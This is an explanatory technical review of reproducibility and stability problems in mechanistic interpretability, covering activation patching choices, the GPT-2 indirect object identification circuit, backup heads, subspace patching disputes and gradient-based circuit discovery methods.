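# Reproducibility and scaling limits of mechanistic interpretability methods

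## What the methods do and what counts as reproducing a result

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Developers design the training process, but they do not write the steps by which the trained network reaches an answer, and in most cases they do not know them, so researchers have to work backwards from the finished network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal.

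These methods usually produce a claim of the form "these parts of the network carry out this task". Such a claim is more valuable if another researcher would reach it using different example sentences or software, but often nobody has checked. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list reproducibility as one of the field's gaps. They write that many techniques have many settings, results vary with seemingly irrelevant factors, and papers often underreport the problem.

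### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the network design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still the field's standard test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, or 156 components.

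The components communicate through the residual stream, a running total that each position carries from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a channel that does no processing of its own. A head or block reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its output back in. If one leaves out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum:

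$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the original token, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $k$, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP block. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Many experiments measure the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a particular wrong one.

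Because each component adds a separate term to the sum, a researcher can remove or swap one term, run the rest of the network, and see how the logits change.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, each of which produces a single number. Trying to understand the block by finding out what each neuron responds to works poorly, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. In one small language model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads have the same problem.

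The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features (distinct, meaningful properties of the input) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this by training very small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it represented four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% sparsity it represented all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Directions that are not perpendicular interfere with each other, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. This interference causes little error when features are rare, because they are seldom active together.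 Real networks also have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$, even though only $n$ directions can be exactly perpendicular.

It is less certain that superposition also occurs in large language models, where Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons. The tools that extract readable features can also succeed where there is no superposition, so their success does not prove that it is present.

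### Patching, circuits and sparse autoencoders

Activation patching replaces the numbers a model component produces on one input (its activations) with those it produces on another, and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of copying activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model's answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, the patched component carries information about the landmark.

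A circuit is a small set of components and connections, called edges, that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. Researchers found the early circuits by hand, through long series of patching experiments. Newer programs score every edge automatically and keep the most important ones.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network meant to address polysemanticity. It learns a large list of directions and rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is a feature, which a person or another model then labels in words. An attribution graph maps how such features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

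### The indirect object identification task

The task of indirect object identification (IOI) recurs throughout this literature. The goal is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the indirect object, "Mary". A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the other.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Working backwards from the logits, they traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes:

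- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
- Induction heads deliver the same signal by another route.
- Previous token heads supply the induction heads with the information they need.
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass the signal on, which steers the name movers away from "John".
- Name mover heads, three of them, copy the remaining name to the output.
- Negative name mover heads, two of them, push against the right answer, for reasons the team could only guess at.
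- Backup name mover heads, eight of them, take over the copying when the regular name movers are disabled.

When the team knocked out every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The team reported gaps in its account. They did not intervene on the MLP blocks. They also searched for groups of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found groups for which the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart, close to the original 3.56.

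The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit has served as a reference more often than any other circuit in a language model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, calls IOI the most-replicated task in circuit discovery and uses the published classes of attention heads to check whether six discovery algorithms find the right components. This is a sensible way to check software, but it treats one team's incomplete result as ground truth.

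### Three things "reproducing" can mean

Some scientific disciplines use "reproducible" for what others call "replicable", and vice versa, according to the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). The report uses "reproducibility" for obtaining consistent results from the same data and code, "replicability" for obtaining consistent results from new data on the same question, and "generalizability" for results that hold in other contexts or populations. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), which reports on a programme at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, adds the word "robust" for work that applies a different analysis to the same data.

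For interpretability it is simplest to separate three questions and give them plain names.

**Rerunning** tests whether the same code on the same data gives the same result. This is the least demanding test, and the National Academies expect computational results to agree close to the last digit in many cases. Interpretability research often fails it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reruns research projects and applied it to 30 of them. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, mostly because of code problems such as missing packages, models that would not load, and arrays of the wrong shape. In one project, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 and the rerun gave 0.72, because the original had scored only a subset of the examples. The 90% is not a failure rate for published papers, because AI agents had produced 20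 of the 30 projects and an item counted as failed if any one of three automated evaluations failed it.

**Stability** means that the answer holds under a reasonable change of sample, seed, setting or tool, while the model and the task stay the same. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) uses "variance" for the effect of resampling the data and "robustness" for the effect of changing the method's settings. It measured variance by drawing 100 new datasets from the original one and rediscovering the circuit on each. A seed normally fixes the random choices in a training run, but in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of how circuits vary with the analyst's choices, it selects which prompts go into the sample.

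**Transfer** means finding the same mechanism in other prompts or other models. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested it on two prompt variants that also repeat the indirect object's name, which should defeat a procedure that discards repeated names. GPT-2 small reused all 26 heads and all the edges of the IOI circuit, and added 10 edges for one variant and 20 for the other. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) applied the IOI analysis to a different task in the larger GPT-2 medium and found that it gave accurate predictions. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares IOI and other circuits across two model families, from 160 million to about 7 billion parameters.

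| Experiment | What changes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Run a project's own code on its own data | Nothing | Rerunning |
| Rediscover a circuit on resampled prompts | The sample | Stability |
| Change the corrupted input, the ablation or the size threshold | A setting | Stability |
| Retrain an SAE on the same model | The SAE's seed | Stability |
| Repeat an analysis in another software library | The tool | Stability |
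| Look for a known circuit in altered prompts | The task | Transfer |
| Look for it in a larger or separately trained model | The model | Transfer |

The line between stability and transfer is partly a matter of judgement. A paraphrased prompt could count as a new sample of the same task or as a slightly different task. Barez and colleagues put paraphrases under stability, on the grounds that rewording should not affect the result, while Méloux and colleagues group them with shifts in the data distribution.

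Transfer between models raises the harder problem of defining "the same circuit". When two models differ only in their random seed, there is no reason to expect a given function to appear in the same attention head of both. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes five ways in which mechanisms could correspond: what they do, when in training they appear, where they sit, how they connect to other components, and which region of the model's weights they occupy. Trott then tracked heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds of each of four small models from Pythia, a family of open research models. The heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps across seeds and sizes, but their position varied considerably more. The result therefore transfers successfully when judged by timing, but only partly when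 judged by position.

### Measuring agreement

Two numbers do most of the work in comparing results. The Jaccard index compares sets, such as the edges of two circuits. It divides the number of items the sets share by the number of items that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits. If two circuits have six edges each and share four, they contain 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 different edges in total, so the index is 4/8 = 0.5. This is stricter than measuring the fraction of each circuit's edges that also appear in the other, which here is two thirds.

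A Jaccard index is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the circuits. Two random selections of a tenth of a model's edges will score about 0.05 on average, but two random selections of half the edges will score about 0.33. *Explanation Multiplicity* compares discovered circuits with random circuits of the same size, using an instability score based on the Jaccard index, where lower is better. The discovered circuits scored 0.27 and the random ones 0.42, so the discovered circuits did vary, but considerably less than they would by chance.

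Cosine similarity compares directions, such as the features of two SAEs. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (−4, 3), score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. Length makes no difference, so (3, 4) and (6, 8), which point in the same direction, score 1. Neighbouring features in the pentagon described above are 72 degrees apart and score about 0.31.

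These measures require shared names for edges and shared axes for directions. Two analyses of the same model have these, but two separately trained models generally do not. Rotating a model's entire residual stream and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would move every direction in it without changing the model's behaviour.

### Reproducible and wrong

None of these scores measures whether an explanation is true. A program that printed the same six edges for every model and task would get a perfect Jaccard index. The National Academies illustrate the point with arrows in an archery target, where a tight cluster in the outer ring is precise but inaccurate. Someone who does not know where the bull's-eye is cannot tell that cluster from a good result. Researchers studying a language model have the same problem, because nobody knows the correct explanation in advance.

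When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads in the IOI circuit at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. Repeating the experiment on the same sentences should give the same small drop, but the conclusion that name movers hardly matter would still be wrong. More generally, Heimersheim and Nanda note that if either of two components is enough to produce the answer, corrupting one at a time shows no effect for either. Catching errors of this kind requires a different test, such as running the method on a network with random weights, where there is no learned mechanism to find.

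Disagreement between analyses is also hard to interpret. If a model contains two redundant routes to an answer, one analysis may find the first and another the second, so the Jaccard index may be near 0 even though both lists are correct. A noisy method or too few prompts could also produce a low score, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

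## Activation patching and the choices that change its answer

Most published circuits rest on activation patching, and researchers often use it to check features found by other means, such as SAEs. Researchers must choose how to corrupt the prompt, in which direction to copy activations and how to score the outcome, and each choice can change which components appear to matter.

### Three runs and a score

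Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe patching as three runs of the same model:

1. The clean run uses a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations.
2. The corrupted run uses a near copy with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, but with one component's activation replaced by the saved one from the clean run.

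The researcher repeats the third run for every component of interest, looking for those that move the answer from Rome towards Paris.

The usual score divides the improvement by the largest improvement available. With $LD$ for the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

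Suppose $LD$ is 9 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The score is (1 + 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.2, so the patch restored a fifth of the lost preference for Paris. A score of 0 means no change, 1 means full restoration, and a negative score means the patch pushed the model further towards Rome.

Patching can find only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Copying activations between these prompts can locate components that process the person's identity, but not components that recognise a political leader or prepare to output a country, because those play the same role in both prompts.

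### Logits against probabilities

The same patch can look small in logits and large in probability. If Paris and Rome were the only possible answers, a logit difference of −1 would give Paris a probability of 27%, a difference of 1 would give 73%, and 9 almost 100%. The patch in the example therefore restored 20% of the logit difference but 63% of the lost probability.

Suppose five components each add 2 to the logit difference, raising it from −1 in the corrupted run to 9 in the clean run. Restoring any one of them in the corrupted run, or removing any one from the clean run, changes the logit difference by 2. But restoring one raises the probability of Paris by 46 percentage points, while removing one lowers it by less than a tenth of a point.

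Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, because it cannot fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda found this with the negative name mover heads of the IOI circuit. In their corrupted run, the model gave the original answer an average probability of 3%, so a negative head could lower it by at most 3 percentage points. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which required a drop of about 2.7 points. One of the two negative heads lowered the probability by 2.2 points and went undetected. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference instead.

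The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises even when a patch only makes the wrong answer less likely. The corrupted run starts with a strong preference for the wrong answer, so a patch that damages the model in a general way can look like a partial restoration. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics and trusting the logit difference most when they conflict.

Researchers do not consistently follow this advice. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, avoids probability as a patching metric because a token's probability decays so fast once it drops out of the top predictions. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), which looks for attention heads that represent concepts, scores each head by the change in the probability of the expected token.

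### Restoring against breaking

The three runs above copy clean activations into a corrupted run, which researchers call denoising. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and illustrate this with a component C that depends on two earlier components, A and B.

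| Arrangement | Restore A alone (denoising) | Corrupt A alone (noising) |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | C fails |
| C needs either A or B | C works again | No effect, because B still works |

Denoising alone will miss A and B in the first arrangement, and noising alone will miss them in the second. A late component restored from the clean run also carries the results of earlier components' computations on the clean prompt, so restoring it can be sufficient to recover the behaviour even when the behaviour depends on several earlier components.

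Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, put a number on the gap between the two directions. They show that a component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus an interaction term:

$$\text{interaction} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{restored}} - Y_{\text{broken}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $Y$ is the model's output score, $Y_{\text{restored}}$ comes from the corrupted run with the component restored, and $Y_{\text{broken}}$ comes from the clean run with the component corrupted. If C scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, the interaction for A is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 when C needs both inputs, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either input is enough. The interaction is zero only when the component's effect adds to that of the rest of the model.

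The team ranked every attention head by both methods and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Agreement depended on how similar the two prompts were. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task in which one word changes from singular to plural, and 0.919 for IOI when the corrupted prompt swapped the names. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names instead, the correlation for IOI fell to 0.509, and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

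The disagreements between denoising and noising follow a pattern. With three unrelated names, denoising ranks one name mover head first among the 144 heads, with an effect of 2.58 on the logit difference. Noising ranks it twelfth, with an effect of 0.29, because other heads can do its job in an otherwise clean run. Noising places all nine of the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads in the top 26, while denoising places only one of them there. Those heads support later heads, so restoring them has little effect while the later heads still lack the other information they need.

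### How to corrupt the prompt

Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of patching methods in 2023. Some earlier researchers had corrupted prompts by adding Gaussian noise to the vectors of the key words, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. Others had replaced the key words with similar ones, such as changing "the Eiffel Tower" to "the Colosseum".

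Zhang and Nanda first revisited a 2022 result by Meng and colleagues, who had used noise to argue that language models recall facts in the MLP blocks of their early-middle layers. They took 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, in windows of five adjacent layers. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, where token replacement produced no salient peak. Across different window sizes, the peak was 2 to 5 times higher under noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper peaks.

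The same result also depended on how many layers were patched together and on the metric. Patching several layers together usually gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects, and 75% higher in one case with five layers. The metric changed which tokens seemed to matter. Under token replacement, the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise and logit difference, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect.

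For IOI in GPT-2 small, they corrupted the second mention of the subject in 500 prompts and patched each head. The table shows how many main heads in each class they detected when scoring by probability.

| Class of head | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name mover | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
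| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Both methods missed most of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the first mention of the subject and the indirect object, almost every combination of corruption and metric found all three.

They suspected that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text does not produce, and offered three pieces of evidence. One duplicate token head, which normally helps with the task, appeared to harm it under noise. The name movers normally give the indirect object 58% of their attention. Swapping the names reversed the roles but kept this pattern, while noise split their attention between the two names, at 26% and 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement (a score of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

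Zhang and Nanda recommended corrupting prompts by replacing tokens instead of adding noise, and measuring the effect with logit difference. They also recommended patching single layers before groups of layers, and trying different tokens to corrupt. Heimersheim and Nanda further supported avoiding noise in 2024, writing that researchers had rarely used it recently and that making the noise slightly weaker can let the model recover the right answer.

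Token replacement with closely matched prompts makes patching more consistent partly by hiding some of the mechanism. Swapping the names brings noising and denoising close to agreement, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising then leaves all four induction heads out of the top 26, including one that ranks second when three unrelated names are used instead. The swapped prompt still contains a repeated name, so it differs less from the original in what repetition-detecting heads respond to.

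### When other heads take over

The backup name movers of the IOI circuit are an example of self-repair, or the Hydra effect, in which other components compensate for the one removed. Ablation therefore understates the removed component's role. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier study in which self-repair compensated for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, ablation usually still detects an important component but shows less than a third of its real effect.

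The backup components are harder to find because they may do almost nothing until something else fails. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding them. The researcher names a set of primary components. The method then measures the effect of ablating each other head twice, once with the primary set in place and once with it removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. Heads that are unimportant or that always matter have about the same effect both times, so only a backup should show large growth.

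They tested the method on the three name movers and eight backup name movers of the IOI circuit. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution to it roughly tripled, from 0.57 to 1.68. They scored the rankings by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head; guessing would give 0.5. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model and 0.767 for the best that measured effects only after the removal.

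Two controls strengthen the result. The team sampled 5,000 random trios of heads and selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal damaged the task and changed the model's output. Removing these trios gave an average of only 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The team also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal outputs, so the backups could not compensate, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

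The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 further tests covering four kinds of head, growth in effect was positively correlated with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads the method selected always completed a circuit better than random heads did, but they outperformed the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. The method also depends on the researcher first identifying the right primary set.

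Researchers do not fully agree about the IOI backups either. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of those four had about the same effect on the logit difference with or without the name movers. Other backups contributed more when the name movers were absent, with one rising from 0.05 to 0.31 and another switching from harming the task to helping it. Gong and colleagues used a different measure, scoring changes across the model's whole output. Both teams' results support the existence of backup behaviour, but it is less certain which heads are responsible for it.

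An effect can even change sign with context. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting all the heads outside the 26-head IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted, so no single number describes the contribution of those heads.

### Activations that the model never produces

Copying an activation from a real prompt does not guarantee a realistic result, because the patched run combines it with activations from a different prompt. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0), so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from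 the centre and outside the disc. They prove that, for almost any shape of natural region, patching single coordinates will eventually produce a point outside it.

They then checked three common kinds of intervention on real models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and patching a trained subspace. All three produced activations measurably different from the natural ones. This can be harmless, because moving an activation in a direction that later layers don't use leaves their output the same.

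An unnatural activation is harmful when it switches on a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which three hidden units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. They took two class B inputs and added the average difference between the classes. Both changed to class A, as a researcher would hope, but for one of them the whole score of 0.5 came from a hidden unit that was inactive on every natural input. When they moved the patched activation to the nearest mixture of real class A activations, the score fell to zero.

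The team also tried training the intervention to stay close to natural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy, but they note that it does not rule out active hidden routes and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) builds a version of the check into software for models that score other models' answers. It flags patched activations that lie far from the normal range and classes them as harmful if they also have a large effect. This is a useful warning, but it does not prove harm, since a large effect could also come from the mechanism under study.

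### The dispute over subspace patching

The risk is greater when researchers patch a single direction within an activation and train that direction to produce the output they want. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can mislead with a network of three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

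Only $h_3$ carries the signal, because $h_1$ varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching $h_3$ would have produced the same output, although this patch left $h_3$ unchanged.

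MLP blocks in transformers have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, a block computes 3,072 neuron activations and compresses them into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues trained two directions to carry the order of the two names in IOI, one in an MLP block and one in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch lowered the logit difference. A value above 100% means the model on average switched to the other name.

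| What they patched | MLP block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the effect in the MLP block depended on dimensions that cannot influence the output by themselves, and patching the whole block did nothing useful. The team could find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

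Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search, the training method in question. They point out that $h_3$, the obviously correct direction in the small network, also fails the test of removing the disconnected part. A combination of $h_2$ and $h_3$ cancels out at the output, and part of $h_3$ lies along that combination. With that part removed, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

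They also question whether the MLP result was a finding. The patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find any structure. A large fall in the logit difference need not mean much either, since a drop in probability from 50.5% to 50.25% halves it without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and argue that a single component that consistently shifts the logit difference by half is significant because a model's behavior usually depends on several components.

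The reply is right that the removal test cannot settle by itself whether a direction is genuine, but it does not address the result with random weights. If training can find an effective direction in a block with random weights, then finding one in a trained block is not evidence that the block carries the information. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, and their measurements agreed with the original. Patching changed the answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. The two teams disagree about what to call the MLP result, but neither thinks GPT-2 stores the order of the names in that block.

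### Which results should survive a change of method

The residual-stream result is a good example of a finding that should hold up. Makelov and colleagues also found the direction without training on the model's answers, by calculating which change to the residual stream would most shift the name movers' attention. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the trained one, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and patching it lowered the logit difference by 111.5%. In addition, everything that earlier layers pass forward at that position goes through the residual stream, so no parallel route can bypass the patch.

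It is safer to claim that a component takes part in a behavior than to claim that it does not. Zhang and Nanda detected only heads from the published IOI circuit, whichever corruption they used, but the heads they missed depended on the corruption. A head that shows no effect may have a backup, may depend on something still corrupted, or may respond to a property that both prompts share. To rule it out, researchers would need to use both noising and denoising, test several corrupted prompts, and ablate the head together with its likely substitutes.

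The exact order of heads is much less likely to survive, especially when the two prompts differ in several ways. The same is true of the height of a peak across layers, the membership of a backup group, and any direction trained inside an MLP block when the only evidence for it is its effect on the output. Measures that need less compute do not avoid the problem. In two reward models, Nadaf compared each component's direct contribution to the score with the effect of patching it, and found average rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03.

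Most of these experiments also average patching scores over hundreds of prompts, which hides how much the scores vary between inputs. That variation matters when a program uses the scores to decide which edges belong in a circuit.

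## Automatic circuit discovery and its sensitivity to data and settings

Patching connections by hand is practical for a few attention heads, but not for a whole model. Each head takes a query, a key and a value as separate inputs from the residual stream. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, when each of these inputs is counted as a separate destination.

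### From a dataset to a circuit

Most current circuit discovery programs follow the same steps:

1. The researcher supplies pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and a metric, such as the logit difference.
2. The program scores every edge on every pair, estimating how much the metric would change if that edge alone carried its corrupted activation.
3. It averages each edge's scores over the dataset.
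4. It keeps the edges with the largest averages, ignoring the sign so that edges working against the right answer can also stay, and drops any that no longer lie on a path from input to output.
5. It runs the model with every other edge held at its corrupted activation, to see how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour.

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, the best-known early program, in 2023. It instead starts with the full graph and moves backwards from the output, removing one edge at a time. After each removal it computes the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new output probabilities are from the full model's. If the removal raises the divergence by less than a threshold $\tau$, the edge stays out; otherwise the program puts it back. Each test depends on which edges are already gone, so the order of testing can affect the result.

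ACDC is slow because it needs at least one run of the model per edge. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. They still preferred ACDC to faster methods that rank edges independently, because the top-ranked edges may not connect into a working circuit. In models above 160 million parameters, ACDC circuits recovered 79–99% of the model's accuracy on a copying task, while circuits of the same size from EAP-IG, one of the ranking methods, recovered 2–15%.

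### Estimating an edge's effect from gradients

The faster methods use gradients instead of patching each edge. A gradient is the rate at which the metric $M$ changes as an activation changes, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for all edges.

To compare the formulas, let $x^0$ be the corrupted input and $x^K$ the clean one, with evenly spaced mixtures of the two prompts' token vectors in between. At step $k$, an edge carries activation $a^k$, and $g^k$ is the gradient of $M$ with respect to that activation. (Activations are vectors, so the programs apply each formula to every entry and add up the results.)

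**Edge attribution patching (EAP)** multiplies the total change in the activation by the gradient at one end:

$$\text{EAP} = (a^K - a^0)\, g^0$$

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each prompt pair. It is accurate if the metric changes linearly with the activation. Some versions take the gradient at the clean input instead.

**EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** uses the average gradient along the way:

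$$\text{EAP-IG} = (a^K - a^0)\, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k$$

**Conductance-based EAP (CEAP)** multiplies each gradient by the distance the activation moved during that step:

$$\text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \,(a^{k+1} - a^k)$$

Wu, Tonin and Cevher introduced CEAP in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) because equal steps in the input do not produce equal steps in the activation. To see why this matters, suppose there are two steps, and edges A and B contribute separately to the metric. A's contribution rises by 3 per unit of activation until its activation reaches 1, then stops rising. B's contribution rises by 1 per unit throughout.

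| | Edge A | Edge B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the start, middle and end | 0, 1, 4 | 0, 2, 4 |
| Gradient in the first and second step | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| True change in the metric | 3 | 4 |
| EAP | 4 × 3 = 12 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| EAP-IG | 4 × (3 + 0)/2 = 6 | 4 × (1 + 1)/2 = 4 |
| CEAP | 3 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 4 |

EAP and EAP-IG both rank A first, although B matters more. EAP-IG gives A's high gradient half the weight, but only a quarter of A's movement happens while the gradient is high. CEAP gives the right values.

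Wu, Tonin and Cevher prove that conductance always ranks edges correctly when their effects simply add up, whereas integrated gradients can rank them incorrectly. Real networks combine effects in more complicated ways. Holding the excluded edges at their corrupted activations also changes the path the remaining activations follow, so the scores no longer describe quite the same process. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect better rankings, but it doesn't guarantee better circuits.

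Relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the gradient in EAP's multiplication with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes an output score backwards through a network and divides it among the parts that contributed. Its rules are meant to be less erratic than gradients where the network is strongly non-linear. RelP needs no intermediate steps, and its circuits can differ from EAP-IG's.

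### Resampling the data

Méloux and colleagues measured how much EAP-IG circuits change with the data on three tasks: IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. In the greater-than task, a prompt such as "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" must be completed to give a later year. In subject-verb agreement, the verb form must match a subject such as "The worker" or "The workers". The study used GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, the base model and one further trained to follow instructions.

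Edge scores varied considerably from prompt to prompt. When the team patched each edge in GPT-2 small individually, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was about half its mean. For the EAP estimates, it often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds variation. Averaging over more prompts reduces the error. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of about 10% of the mean, which is precise enough to tell a strong edge from a weak one but not to rank many edges with similar scores near the cutoff.

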